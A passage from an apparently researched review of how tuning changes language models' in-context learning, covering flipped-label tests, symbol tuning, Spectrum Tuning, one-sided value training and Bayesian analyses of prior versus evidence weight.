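The exception was a task about drawing coloured balls from an urn, on which the tuned Llama did better. The tuned Gemma and Qwen did worse on all seven tasks. Sorensen and colleagues include the Llama result in their table, but write that tuned models did worse on every task.

The same experiment showed that the tuned models' probabilities were already too concentrated without any examples, so a high loss with examples doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored them. Spreading out the probabilities afterwards could also correct much of the overconfidence, lowering the loss without changing the top answers. The 35 drops in accuracy are therefore better evidence of weaker steering than the much larger increases in loss, but because of the averaging, even the accuracy drops don't isolate what the models learned from the examples.

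The base models' losses also reflect more than learning. On the flight task, a model that gave each of the three options equal probability would have a loss of about 1.10, which is lower than the loss of any of the six models. The base models probably gave some probability to text that wasn't a valid answer. Their accuracy of 41% to 44% was also not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so they had little steering ability for tuning to damage.

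Overconfidence still causes practical problems. It misleads anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide when to ask a person for confirmation, and it makes repeated samples too similar. Sorensen and colleagues asked models for 100 answers to simple requests such as naming a US state or a chemical element. With a description and three examples, the base models gave about 44 different valid answers on average, and the tuned models gave about 21.

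### The number game

The number game is the clearest exception to the drop in accuracy. It comes from research on how people infer a concept from a few cases. A person sees some numbers that belong to an unknown set and judges whether another number belongs too. The model sees some of that person's judgments and has to predict the next one.

In the sample prompt, one set contains 48, 78, 38 and 98, and the person says that 90, 41 and 10 don't belong, which fits the rule "numbers ending in 8". Another set contains 4, 16 and 12, which could be multiples of four or just even numbers. Of the tasks in the table, this one is the closest to the ambiguous demonstrations of Si and colleagues, because several rules fit the numbers and the task is to infer which one the person had in mind.

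The tuned version was more accurate in all three families, by 1.3 points for Gemma, 1.2 for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama. The gains for Gemma and Qwen are small, but they count against the idea that tuning always makes a model worse at inferring rules from a few cases.

People may largely agree about which concepts are natural. If so, a model could do well in the number game by recognising concepts such as "multiples of four", and would need to learn less about the individual. The number game would then depend more on existing ability than the flight task does. Sorensen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

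Their results also don't show which rule a model followed when it was wrong. A tuned model that gets a traveller's preferences wrong may have applied a general rule that everyone prefers cheap flights, or it may have picked up the wrong pattern from the examples. The results don't cover models with more than 14 billion weights.

### Rules with no familiar meaning

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested language models on patterns unrelated to personal taste or public opinion. A hidden program turns one string of bits into another. The model sees up to eight input-output pairs, one after another, and predicts the output for a new input.

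The researchers enumerated every valid program up to a fixed length and gave shorter programs more weight. Given that weighting, they could calculate exactly how much probability each output should have after each example. A model scores 1 if its probabilities match this reference, and random keystrokes would score 0.5.

Two model families in the study have base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same size. The table shows the match to the reference and how often adding another example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, over 120 tasks.

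| Model | Match to the reference | Correct answers lost after a further example |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B, base | 0.47 | 9 |
| Ministral-3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.39 | 39 |
| Ministral-3-14B, reasoning | 0.36 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 0.45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 0.33 | 69 |

The lower match after tuning is weak evidence of worse inference, although it resembles the effect that Sorensen and colleagues found. The score also includes a second task, in which the model continues a program's output one symbol at a time. In that task, 89% of the mismatch concerned whether the output was about to end, and the ranking of the models largely disappeared when Ozelim and Zenil scored only the bits. Many models gave a high probability to the output ending before its first symbol. Ozelim and Zenil suspect this comes from chat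 formatting, which trains a model to mark the end of its turn.

The reference isn't the only reasonable standard either. The prompt mentions a fixed program but doesn't describe the programming language or the preference for short programs. A model with different expectations about programs would score badly even if it updated them perfectly.

The count of lost answers avoids most of these problems because it depends only on whether each answer was right. A good learner may drop a correct answer early, when a wrong program still fits the examples. The reference did this 46 times, always at the first or second example, and recovered every time. The tuned models lost more correct answers than their base versions in both families, even though tuning left accuracy about the same. Ozelim and Zenil take this as a sign that tuning makes models less able to hold on to a hypothesis.

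That would be a different weakness from stubbornness. Si and colleagues' tuned model kept labelling reviews by sentiment despite eight counterexamples, while these models abandoned correct answers after seeing examples consistent with those answers. A tuned model could easily have both weaknesses if it sticks to familiar tasks but follows unfamiliar ones unreliably. Two model families are too few to generalise from, though. The base Qwen abandoned almost as many correct answers as the instruction-tuned Ministral, so model family made about as much difference as tuning.

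Examples may do harm partly because models copy outputs from them. In an analysis of wrong answers from 42 runs of models served through APIs, 41% of the wrong answers were copied from an example's output, and the share rose to 70% when the prompt contained eight examples. The analysis did not compare base models with tuned ones, so copying may have little to do with tuning.

### Reasoning models and few-shot prompts

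Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often by rewarding correct solutions to problems that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that for the reasoning model it introduces, "few-shot prompting consistently degrades its performance". The paper lists this effect among the model's limitations, without figures, and advises users to describe the problem directly, specify the output format and leave out examples.

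A later test, *Absurd World* (2026), is consistent with it. The test alters the rules of everyday situations to measure reasoning. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00 without examples and between 0.88 and 0.98 with them, depending on the rules. But the drop wasn't specific to reasoning models. Under one set of rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.89 to 0.67 with examples, while Qwen 2.5 72B stayed nearly perfect throughout.

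In contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that most R1 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights did best with exactly one worked example on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Further examples rarely improved results and often worsened them, especially the second and third.

That one example reportedly improved scores by up to 467% over a prompt that only asked the question. A gain that large is possible only if the model started below 18%, so the example may have corrected for a poor baseline prompt rather than taught the model anything about the problems.

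These results are compatible if examples help a reasoning model mainly by showing it how to set out its work. One example would usually be enough for that, and a clear instruction might work just as well. Worked solutions could also interfere with a method of reasoning the model already has. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

A reasoning model that is less accurate with examples may also still be using them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 readily follows the prompt when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Such a model might do worse with examples because it follows them too closely. This would be a fault on a competition problem, but it could help the model predict the choices of the traveller who always takes the flight with the most stops. These studies used problems with a single correct answer, so they can't show whether reasoning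 training makes a model better or worse at learning someone's unusual preferences.

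## Training experiments on what causes or reverses the change

Developers change many things at once when they tune a model, so comparing the tuned model with its base version rarely shows what caused a difference. Researchers can get closer to the cause by tuning models themselves and changing only one part of the training at a time.

In two experiments, extra training made models better at learning from the examples in a prompt. In a third, it mostly made their probabilities more realistic, and in a fourth, it made models worse at following a point of view that their training didn't favour. Two of the four used only a few hundred prompts or questions for each model, so these habits seem fairly easy to change in either direction. None of them repeats Si and colleagues' test with ambiguous demonstrations, so we learn more from them about how models use examples than about which of two features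 a model prefers.

### Practice at choosing between two features

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-002 did so well on AmbiBench, their set of six sentence-labelling tasks, because of the few-shot prompts that contractors had written for InstructGPT's training. If some of those prompts fitted more than one rule, the model would have had practice at working out which rule the writer meant.

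They tested this idea by fine-tuning davinci, so the base model is known. The six tasks form three pairs, such as subject and location. In each run, they trained davinci on two pairs and tested it on the third. The training set had only 272 prompts, 68 for each of the four training tasks, and each prompt contained 4 to 20 labelled sentences.

A control run used the same kinds of sentences, but only the feature that determined the label varied within a prompt. If the label depended on whether the subject was a person or an animal, for example, every sentence might be set indoors. In the main run the location varied too, so davinci had to infer which feature determined the label.

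After the main run, davinci matched text-davinci-002 on all three held-out pairs, and it seemed to do slightly better over the first eight sentences. The control run had the same layout, sentence patterns and letters X and Y but brought no improvement, so familiarity with these can't explain the gain.

In the training prompts, as in the AmbiBench tests, a few sentences were usually enough to show which of the two features determined the labels. Only about 3% of the prompts were still ambiguous before the last label, with both features fitting the earlier sentences. Davinci was therefore mostly learning to use evidence that had already ruled out one feature, so the experiment reveals little about which feature it would choose when both still fit.

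The skill may also be narrow. The held-out tasks, like the training tasks, use short sentences with the same layout in which exactly two features vary, so we don't know whether the training would help a model learn from 16 film reviews. The result shows that a few hundred prompts of the right kind would have been enough to teach text-davinci-002 its skill, but not that it learned the skill this way, since some of it may have come from its newer base model.

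### Tuning with labels that have no relevant meaning

In the PaLM comparison, instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse this in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They argue that ordinary tuning data doesn't require a model to learn from demonstrations, because the instruction and the label words already show what the task is.

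Symbol tuning removes both clues. Each training prompt has no instruction and contains 2 to 10 demonstrations per class from one of 22 classification datasets. The method replaces each label throughout the prompt with a symbol chosen at random from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and unrelated English words. To predict the next label, the model has to work out from the demonstrations which symbol goes with which kind of text.

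The researchers trained Flan-PaLM models this way for 1,000 to 4,000 steps. For comparison, they trained other copies for the same number of steps on the original instruction-tuning data, so only the data differed.

The table shows accuracy with flipped labels on six two-class datasets that neither kind of tuning had used. In this study, answers count as correct if they match the flipped labels, so a higher score means the model followed the demonstrations more often.

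| Flan-PaLM model | Before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 26.5 | 26.3 | 53.0 |
| 62 billion | 23.8 | 24.2 | 57.5 |
| 62 billion, longer pretraining | 27.3 | 26.5 | 62.3 |
| 540 billion | 20.7 | 19.2 | 54.7 |

More instruction tuning changed almost nothing, so the gains come from the symbol data. Wei and colleagues describe the average after symbol tuning as not significantly better than guessing. That is fair for the smallest and largest models, but 62.3% is clearly above 50%, because with 400 test cases chance would move an average by only about five points either way.

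A score near 50% also reflects a larger change than it seems to, because a model that ignored the flipped labels would score around 20%. If we assume each answer either follows or ignores the flipped labels, the first 62-billion-weight model went from following them in less than one in ten answers to about six in ten. Scores varied widely around the average from one dataset to another. Symbol-tuned models did much better than guessing on some datasets, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones, so they must have done considerably worse on others.

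Untuned PaLM models had similar or slightly lower averages, so symbol tuning seems to have roughly reversed the loss caused by instruction tuning.

### Why the symbols had to include real words

The most informative part of the study used only one kind of symbol at a time. These are the results for the 62-billion-weight model, in percent. The unrelated-label column covers eleven datasets, on which guessing would score 42.4%.

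| Symbols used in tuning | Unrelated labels, no instruction | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| No symbol tuning | 50.5 | 23.8 |
| Numbers | 52.7 | 30.7 |
| Letter combinations | 59.4 | 33.5 |
| Words | 60.7 | 54.2 |

Letter combinations and words helped the model learn unrelated labels almost equally well. For flipped labels, words helped three times as much as letter combinations. The other two models in this comparison showed the same pattern.

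In the rough sum used for the PaLM results, training with either words or letter combinations as labels increased $d$, the pull of the demonstrations, but only words did much to reduce $m$, the pull of a label's ordinary meaning. A plausible reason is that a letter combination has little meaning to ignore. To learn that "apple" stands for a favourable review, a model has to ignore the word's ordinary meaning, and it then seems to do the same with "positive" and "negative".

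Mixing symbol data with ordinary instruction data had a similar result. With only 16% symbol data in the mixture, the model got most of the benefit on unrelated labels, but its ability to follow flipped labels kept improving as the share rose. Ordinary instruction data seems to reinforce the model's reliance on the usual meanings of label words.

As a check, Wei and colleagues also assigned a random symbol to each demonstration separately, so there was no pattern to learn. Training on this data didn't help with unrelated labels and sometimes made the model worse. Unusual words in the training data are therefore not enough, and the demonstrations also have to predict the answer.

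Symbol tuning also improved performance on some tasks other than classification. On tasks that require changing a list of numbers according to a hidden rule, such as removing the last item, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.4% after symbol tuning and 23.1% after the same amount of extra instruction tuning. The tuning data contained no tasks of this type. For the largest model, the difference was only about four percentage points.

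With ordinary labels and an instruction, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, perhaps because it had started to treat every label as arbitrary, even when the label's meaning would have helped. The larger models improved slightly in the same test.

Symbol tuning may not change which features a model prefers, and it could even strengthen a preference for conventional ones. The 22 datasets include sentiment, paraphrase and entailment tasks, and the symbols still stand for these familiar distinctions. A model trained this way learns that "foo" and "bar" could mean anything, but also that reviews labelled "foo" and "bar" usually differ in sentiment. If its examples were positive film reviews with one label and negative restaurant reviews with the other, it might be more likely than before to label new reviews by sentiment rather than topic. Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

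### What a correlation between scores can show

Other evidence suggests that tuning changes less than these experiments imply. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) that tuned models' scores across tasks correlate with the scores their base models get with examples in the prompt. Tasks that are hard for a base model with examples tend to stay hard after tuning.

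This supports the first expectation about tuning, that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability and tuning makes that ability easier to use. It is also a reason not to expect tuning to add skills that the base model lacks.

But the correlation doesn't show that the two models infer the same rule from the same examples. On most benchmarks, the intended rule and its alternatives give the same answer to nearly every question. Suppose they give the same answer to 95% of the questions in each of several datasets. A model that follows the intended rule and one that follows an alternative would then differ by at most five points on each dataset, while scores might range from 50% to 95% across datasets. The two models' scores would correlate strongly even though the models answered differently whenever the rules did.

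A correlation also ignores any difference that is the same everywhere. If tuning raised every score by ten points, the correlation would be perfect.

Symbol tuning more than doubled the 62-billion-weight Flan-PaLM's accuracy on flipped labels, but its average score with ordinary labels and no instruction rose only from 70.0% to 70.8%. Testing the model only with ordinary labels would therefore have missed the change.

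### Training on many answers from one source

Spectrum Tuning is a method that Sorensen and colleagues developed after finding that tuned models adapt poorly to new information in a prompt. It trains a base model on collections of outputs that all come from one source, such as one person's survey answers or repeated draws from the same random process. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a task from the training collection, with its description and a set of examples. Some examples have both an input and an output, and others have only an output.
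2. Put the examples in random order.
3. Place the description at the start of the sequence. In a random 20% of cases, leave it out.
4. Add the examples one after another, with a marker at the end of each output.
5. Have the model predict every output from everything that precedes it, and calculate the loss on the outputs and their end markers only. If there is no description, skip the first output, because nothing tells the model what to expect.
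6. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and go on to the next task. Stop after one pass through the data.

For a description $z$ and examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid z, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k),$$

with the sum starting at $k=2$ when the description is missing.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, which gives it practice at adjusting to a particular person or process.

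Because this loss penalises overconfidence, the model achieves the lowest loss when its probabilities match how often each output occurs. Stopping after one pass also matters, because a model that sees the same outputs again can start to memorise them.

Sorensen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on 38,800 sequences and tested them on tasks from sources they had kept out of training. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for the base model and then after Spectrum Tuning.

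| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 42.1 → 42.6 | 41.1 → 44.3 | 41.6 → 41.7 |
| UK opinions | 24.4 → 23.8 | 20.3 → 23.5 | 20.2 → 20.8 |
| Flights | 41.2 → 39.8 | 43.7 → 43.7 | 42.0 → 33.4 |
| Chatbot preferences | 38.0 → 38.6 | 52.0 → 51.4 | 36.0 → 38.9 |
| Number game | 64.3 → 70.2 | 69.8 → 70.6 | 62.5 → 69.1 |

Accuracy was statistically unchanged in ten of the 15 comparisons, higher in three and lower in two. Loss improved much more consistently. It was lower than the base model's in 14 comparisons and lower than that of the developer's tuned version in all 15. The new models were also usually better calibrated on the five tasks.

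A model's loss can fall without the model learning more from the examples. On the flight task, Llama's loss fell from 1.45 to 1.12 while its accuracy dropped to 33.4%, and both final values are close to what guessing would give. Llama apparently learned to put its probability on valid answers but forgot, or stopped using, the little it could infer about the traveller.

The results are more encouraging on the number game, the task most like inferring a rule from a few cases. Two of the three models gained about six points, and their accuracy was also higher than that of the developers' tuned versions.

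### Which part of Spectrum Tuning helps

Sorensen and colleagues also changed one part of Spectrum Tuning at a time. The next table shows loss and accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks, relative to the standard method. The last column gives the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts when the prompt contained three examples and no description. All figures are averages over the three model families.

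| Model or training | Loss | Accuracy | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42.1 |
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.99 | 37.2 |
| Developer's tuned model | 2.62 | 0.98 | 21.5 |
| Loss on the first output only | 1.03 | 1.00 | 33.0 |
| Loss on the last output only | 1.02 | 0.99 | 35.4 |
| Smaller set, ordinary capability tasks | 1.03 | 0.99 | 21.2 |
| Smaller set, the usual varied tasks | 1.03 | 1.00 | 35.5 |
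| Standard method, starting from the tuned model | 1.08 | 1.02 | 42.0 |

The last row shows that the damage to a tuned model's probabilities is largely reversible. Spectrum Tuning reduced the relative loss from 2.62 to 1.08 and nearly doubled the number of valid answers. The tuned model had evidently kept the base model's range of answers, or could at least relearn it easily.

The two smaller sets, each with 3,900 sequences in the same format, test whether training on questions with a single right answer causes the problem. Models trained on ordinary capability tasks gave 21.2 different valid answers, about as few as the developers' tuned versions, while models trained on varied tasks gave 35.5. The gap almost disappeared when the prompt also contained a description (39.5 compared with 40.8). Without a description, the models trained on capability tasks may just have been worse at working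 out what kind of answer to give.

Training on single right answers didn't reproduce the tuned models' very high loss, since both smaller sets gave a relative loss of 1.03. Overconfidence on that scale must require something more, perhaps much longer training, chat data or reinforcement learning.

Accuracy hardly varies between the rows, and small differences in loss should also be interpreted cautiously, because the loss was sensitive to how the format markers were initialized. Taking their starting values from ordinary bracket symbols instead of the tuned model raised the loss by 43%, more than any change to the training data or to which outputs counted. Spectrum Tuning does not replace ordinary tuning, because its models perform about as well as base models on general benchmarks and worse than the developers' tuned versions.

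### Training towards one side of a question

Most of the experiments so far were designed to improve how models adapt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) instead trained models towards one of two points of view and measured what happened to the other.

Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. Each answer represents one side of one of six cultural values. In the trip example, the two sides are a preference for certainty and a tolerance of uncertainty. For each side of each value, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose that side every time, using 219 to 254 questions. They set aside other questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

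At intervals during training, they gave the models three tests:

- **Default:** the model answers without being told which side to take.
- **Steering:** an instruction describes one side and tells the model to answer accordingly. A question counts as a success only if the model can follow both sides.
- **Recognition:** the model has to say which answer expresses a given side, and again it has to get both sides right.

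All three models soon chose the trained side on nearly every held-out question in the default test, as intended. But they also became steadily harder to steer towards the other side, even on topics the training hadn't covered. On the multiple-choice questions where steering failed, they picked the trained side regardless of the instruction.

Random answers would count as successes on the steering score about a quarter of the time, while a model that always takes the same side would score zero. A score near zero therefore means that the model consistently follows one side, though it may still have some understanding of the other.

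The free-text answers support this reading. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to take the opposing side declined later in training than it did on multiple-choice questions. Some versions that no longer selected the opposing answer could still argue for it.

Training methods other than supervised training also had these effects. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with a reward model and GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. In both cases, steering became harder as they weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

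The mathematics of reward training explains why a slight preference can produce a strong default. Take the objective given earlier for InstructGPT, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If every answer on one side earns a reward that is higher by $\Delta$ than every answer on the other, then at the optimum

$$\text{new odds} \geq \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by at least $e^5$, or about 148. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to keep the mix of viewpoints close to a chosen target. In two preliminary runs, the penalty moved the default mix towards the target, but they haven't yet established whether it also keeps models steerable.

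### Restoring recognition

Recognition often declined at about the same rate as steering. The trained models usually failed to identify the answer that expressed the opposing side. Cases where they recognised the answer but did not give it were much less common.

To test whether recognition and steering were linked, the researchers trained the final versions of Llama 3.1 only on recognition questions. Both scores started near zero and exceeded 90% on held-out questions after a small number of updates. The models mostly kept their trained default, so a strong default doesn't have to make a model hard to steer.

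Llama recovered so quickly that it probably didn't have to relearn the opposing values from scratch. More likely, the earlier training had taught it to give one kind of answer to any question of this form, regardless of the prompt's instructions, and the recognition questions made its answers depend on those instructions again. Dierking and colleagues point out that their steering and recognition prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between nearly identical tasks.

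They steered the models only with instructions, never with demonstrations, so we don't know whether ten worked examples of the opposing choice would have succeeded where an instruction failed. GPT-4.1 mini had already been tuned when the experiment began, so its results show the effect of further, deliberately one-sided training, not the full change from a base model to a tuned one.

The multiple-choice scores also have a technical weakness. The researchers trained the open models on complete answers but tested them by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B. In some runs, training left almost no probability on either letter, so the test compared two very small numbers. Each setting also had only one training run, although the pattern across six values and three models is unlikely to be due to chance.

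Dierking and colleagues cite a finding that fits with theirs but concerns facts instead of values. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2025), Goyal, Baek and colleagues found that when information in the prompt contradicts what a model has memorised, the model's reliance on the prompt first rises during instruction tuning and then falls. If preferences between rules change in the same way, a short period of tuning could make a model more responsive to examples and a longer one less so. That might explain some of the disagreement between studies that test only the finished model.

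### The ingredients these experiments identify

Most of these experiments show what can reverse a change, which is weaker evidence about its original cause, because a remedy can work without undoing that cause. Still, they identify four aspects of tuning that affect how a model uses examples.

The best evidence comes from training Flan-PaLM with meaningful but irrelevant words as labels, which more than doubled its score on flipped labels. The same amount of extra instruction tuning left that score unchanged. Using numbers or letter combinations as labels had much less effect, so the improvement seems to come mainly from practice at setting aside a word's usual meaning.

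Training on ambiguous examples helps a model use later evidence to choose between two features. The control run makes this result convincing for davinci on AmbiBench, but nobody has shown that it holds for longer texts or more familiar tasks.

The evidence on training with single right answers is mixed. Such training can make a model's answers less varied when the prompt has no description, but in the one direct comparison it did not clearly reduce accuracy or make the model as severely overconfident as the developers' tuned models.

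Training a model on one-sided targets can make it ignore an explicit request for the other side, at least in multiple-choice tests. Sentiment datasets are similarly one-sided, because their labels always depend on a review's sentiment and never on its source or length. Training on such data could plausibly produce the persistent preference for sentiment that Si and colleagues saw in text-davinci-002. Testing this would require training a model to label by one feature and then giving it demonstrations that label by another.

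## Explanations of the change

If a model keeps sorting reviews by sentiment whatever its examples show, it may have started with too high a probability that sentiment is the rule, or it may give too little weight to examples that contradict that rule. Tuning could cause either fault, and researchers often can't distinguish them from a single test result. Many researchers describe in-context learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, which represents the initial probability and the weight of the evidence as separate quantities.

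### In-context learning as inference about the task

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues gave the first account of this kind in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that identifies the text as a biography can predict the next word better. Similarly, given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", a model that recognises the pattern of a biography will supply "Polish".

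Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that governs a document its concept. For a few-shot prompt, the concept is the task, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{task}) \times P(\text{examples} \mid \text{task}).$$

The prior, $P(\text{task})$, is the probability of the task before any examples are given. The likelihood, $P(\text{examples} \mid \text{task})$, is how probable the examples are if that is the task. The model's prediction is an average of what each task would predict, weighted by the task's probability given the examples.

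The main theorem assumes that the model fits its pretraining text perfectly and that the task occurs in that text. It also assumes that each example carries enough information to distinguish the right task from every other and to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. Under these assumptions, the model's answers approach the highest possible accuracy as the number of examples grows without limit.

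Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small models trained on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed on concepts that were absent from pretraining. Rearranging the same four examples could also change accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

The theory covers only pretraining. The theorem doesn't support the further assumption that a tuned model makes the same kind of inference with a different prior. The assumption is still useful because it leads to testable predictions.

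### What each kind of example measures

Suppose a user intends rule $A$ and the model tends towards rule $B$. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations, with texts $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the odds in favour of $B$ after the model has read them are

$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}.$$

Both rules predict the label of an ambiguous demonstration equally well, so each fraction in the product equals 1 and the odds do not change. Tests with such demonstrations therefore measure the prior.

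The equation leaves out the evidence from the texts themselves. A mixture of film and restaurant reviews may suggest sorting by topic more strongly than an ordinary sentiment dataset does. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the inputs are also evidence, so the "prior" in these tests is the model's preference after it has seen the kind of text and the layout.

A disambiguating demonstration does change the odds. How much depends on how far the learner trusts the labels. If it assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are mistakes, then a label that fits only $A$ has probability $1-\varepsilon$ under $A$ and $\varepsilon$ under $B$. The example therefore counts

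$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of $A$. A learner that expects 20% mistakes gives it a weight of 4 to 1, and one that expects 40% mistakes gives it only 1.5 to 1.

In a hypothetical example of how the prior and the weight combine, the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the intended rule, and each disambiguating demonstration multiplies the odds in the rule's favor by 4. Three demonstrations multiply the odds by 64, which isn't enough to overcome the prior, but four multiply them by 256, so the model then prefers the intended rule. The table gives the number of demonstrations needed in this case and three others.

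| Invented prior odds against the intended rule | Each example counts 4 to 1 | Each example counts 1.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 9,999 to 1 | 7 | 23 |

Instruction tuning could strengthen a model's prior, reduce the weight it gives each example, or do both. If each example favors the correct rule by 4 to 1, a prior a hundred times stronger against that rule takes only about three more examples to overcome. Reducing the weight of the examples slows learning more, because the loss recurs with every example. If a model still follows the wrong rule after eight examples, that result doesn't show which change tuning made.

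Varying the number of examples can separate the prior from the weight given to each example. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line whose height at zero examples gives the prior and whose slope gives that weight. The rough sum used earlier for the PaLM results has the same form. The pull of a label's meaning, $m$, corresponds to the prior, and the pull of the demonstrations, $d$, grows with the number of examples. Tests with flipped labels therefore measure both quantities at once.

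Measured learning curves are not always straight. With flipped labels on SST-2, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the ordinary label about five times as often as the flipped one after two examples, twice as often after four and 0.6 times as often after eight. Each added example divided these odds by about 1.6 between two and four examples, and by about 1.35 between four and eight.

### Separating prior and weight in the GPT-3 results

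We can roughly estimate a model's prior odds of following sentiment, and the weight it gives each contrary example, from Si and colleagues' sentiment tests. Si and colleagues report how often each model followed sentiment when the demonstrations were ambiguous, and how often it did when eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted sentiment. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the ambiguous prompts give the prior odds. The change in the odds, spread evenly over the eight contrary examples, gives the weight of each.

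| Feature competing with sentiment | Prior odds for sentiment: base | Prior odds for sentiment: tuned | Weight of each contrary example: base | Weight of each contrary example: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | 58 to 1 | 110 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Length | 62 to 1 | 70 to 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Words in capitals | 12 to 1 | 62 to 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Keyword | 21 to 1 | 44 to 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
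| Source | 1.3 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The tuned model had higher prior odds for sentiment against every competing feature, although the difference for length is too small to be meaningful. The weight of the evidence did not change consistently. Contrary examples counted for less in the tuned model when the competing feature was punctuation or length, and for slightly more in the other three cases.

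The tuned model started further from the alternative than the base model did, and moving from 2% to 34% takes more evidence than moving from 4.5% to 37%. The raw percentages, which made the base model look at least as responsive to counterexamples on all four superficial features, can therefore understate the tuned model's responsiveness. The tuned model's stronger prior explains most of the table. The main exception is punctuation, where eight contrary examples hardly moved the tuned model.

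The estimates are crude because a share of test reviews isn't a measure of a model's confidence in a rule, and some of the odds come from only a few reviews. The earlier cautions about erratic answers and different base models also apply.

### Recognising a task and learning one

In separate research, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made a similar division through experiments rather than mathematics. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, they replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and tested six models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets with 16 demonstrations. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than five points. Even with random labels, the demonstrations helped because they showed the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

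Even a perfect Bayesian learner would do well with random labels if its prior favoured the usual pairing. In a two-class task, random labels agree with that pairing about half the time, so the evidence for and against it roughly cancels out. Good performance with random labels therefore does not show that the models ignored the labels. Labels that are always wrong are a harder test, and with those GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly ten points on classification.

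The most relevant result in this study concerns MetaICL, a version of the small base model GPT-2 Large tuned on many datasets with demonstrations in the prompts. Random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Even when every label was wrong, it kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple choice. With one scoring method, it kept most of the benefit when the demonstrations were random sentences with random labels.

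Min and colleagues suggest that this sort of tuning teaches a model to use the simplest clues in a prompt, such as the set of labels, and to ignore how texts are paired with labels, which is harder to use. The simple clues are usually enough in ordinary tuning data. However, MetaICL has fewer than a billion weights, and its developers tuned it on demonstrations without written instructions, so it is only a rough stand-in for a modern chat model.

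Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two abilities involved task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the texts and labels, regardless of which label goes with which text. If a model relied on this ability alone, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change its answers. Task learning means picking up a new pairing of texts and labels from the demonstrations.

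The study tested base versions of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT on 16 classification datasets, using random labels to measure task recognition and arbitrary labels, such as numbers or letters, to measure task learning. Even models with 350 million parameters could recognize tasks, but recognition hardly improved with model size or more examples, while learning improved with both. With 16 examples, davinci and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones. Learning improved less on natural language inference, which is a harder task.

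An ambiguous prompt with digits as labels requires both learning and recognition. The model has to learn which digit goes with which group of texts, but it can't tell from the pairing whether the groups differ by sentiment or by source, so it has to rely on recognition for that. This explains how tuning could make a model better at learning new label words and also more likely to assume a conventional task. Pan and colleagues warn that apparent learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps an arbitrary symbol onto a distinction it already knows.

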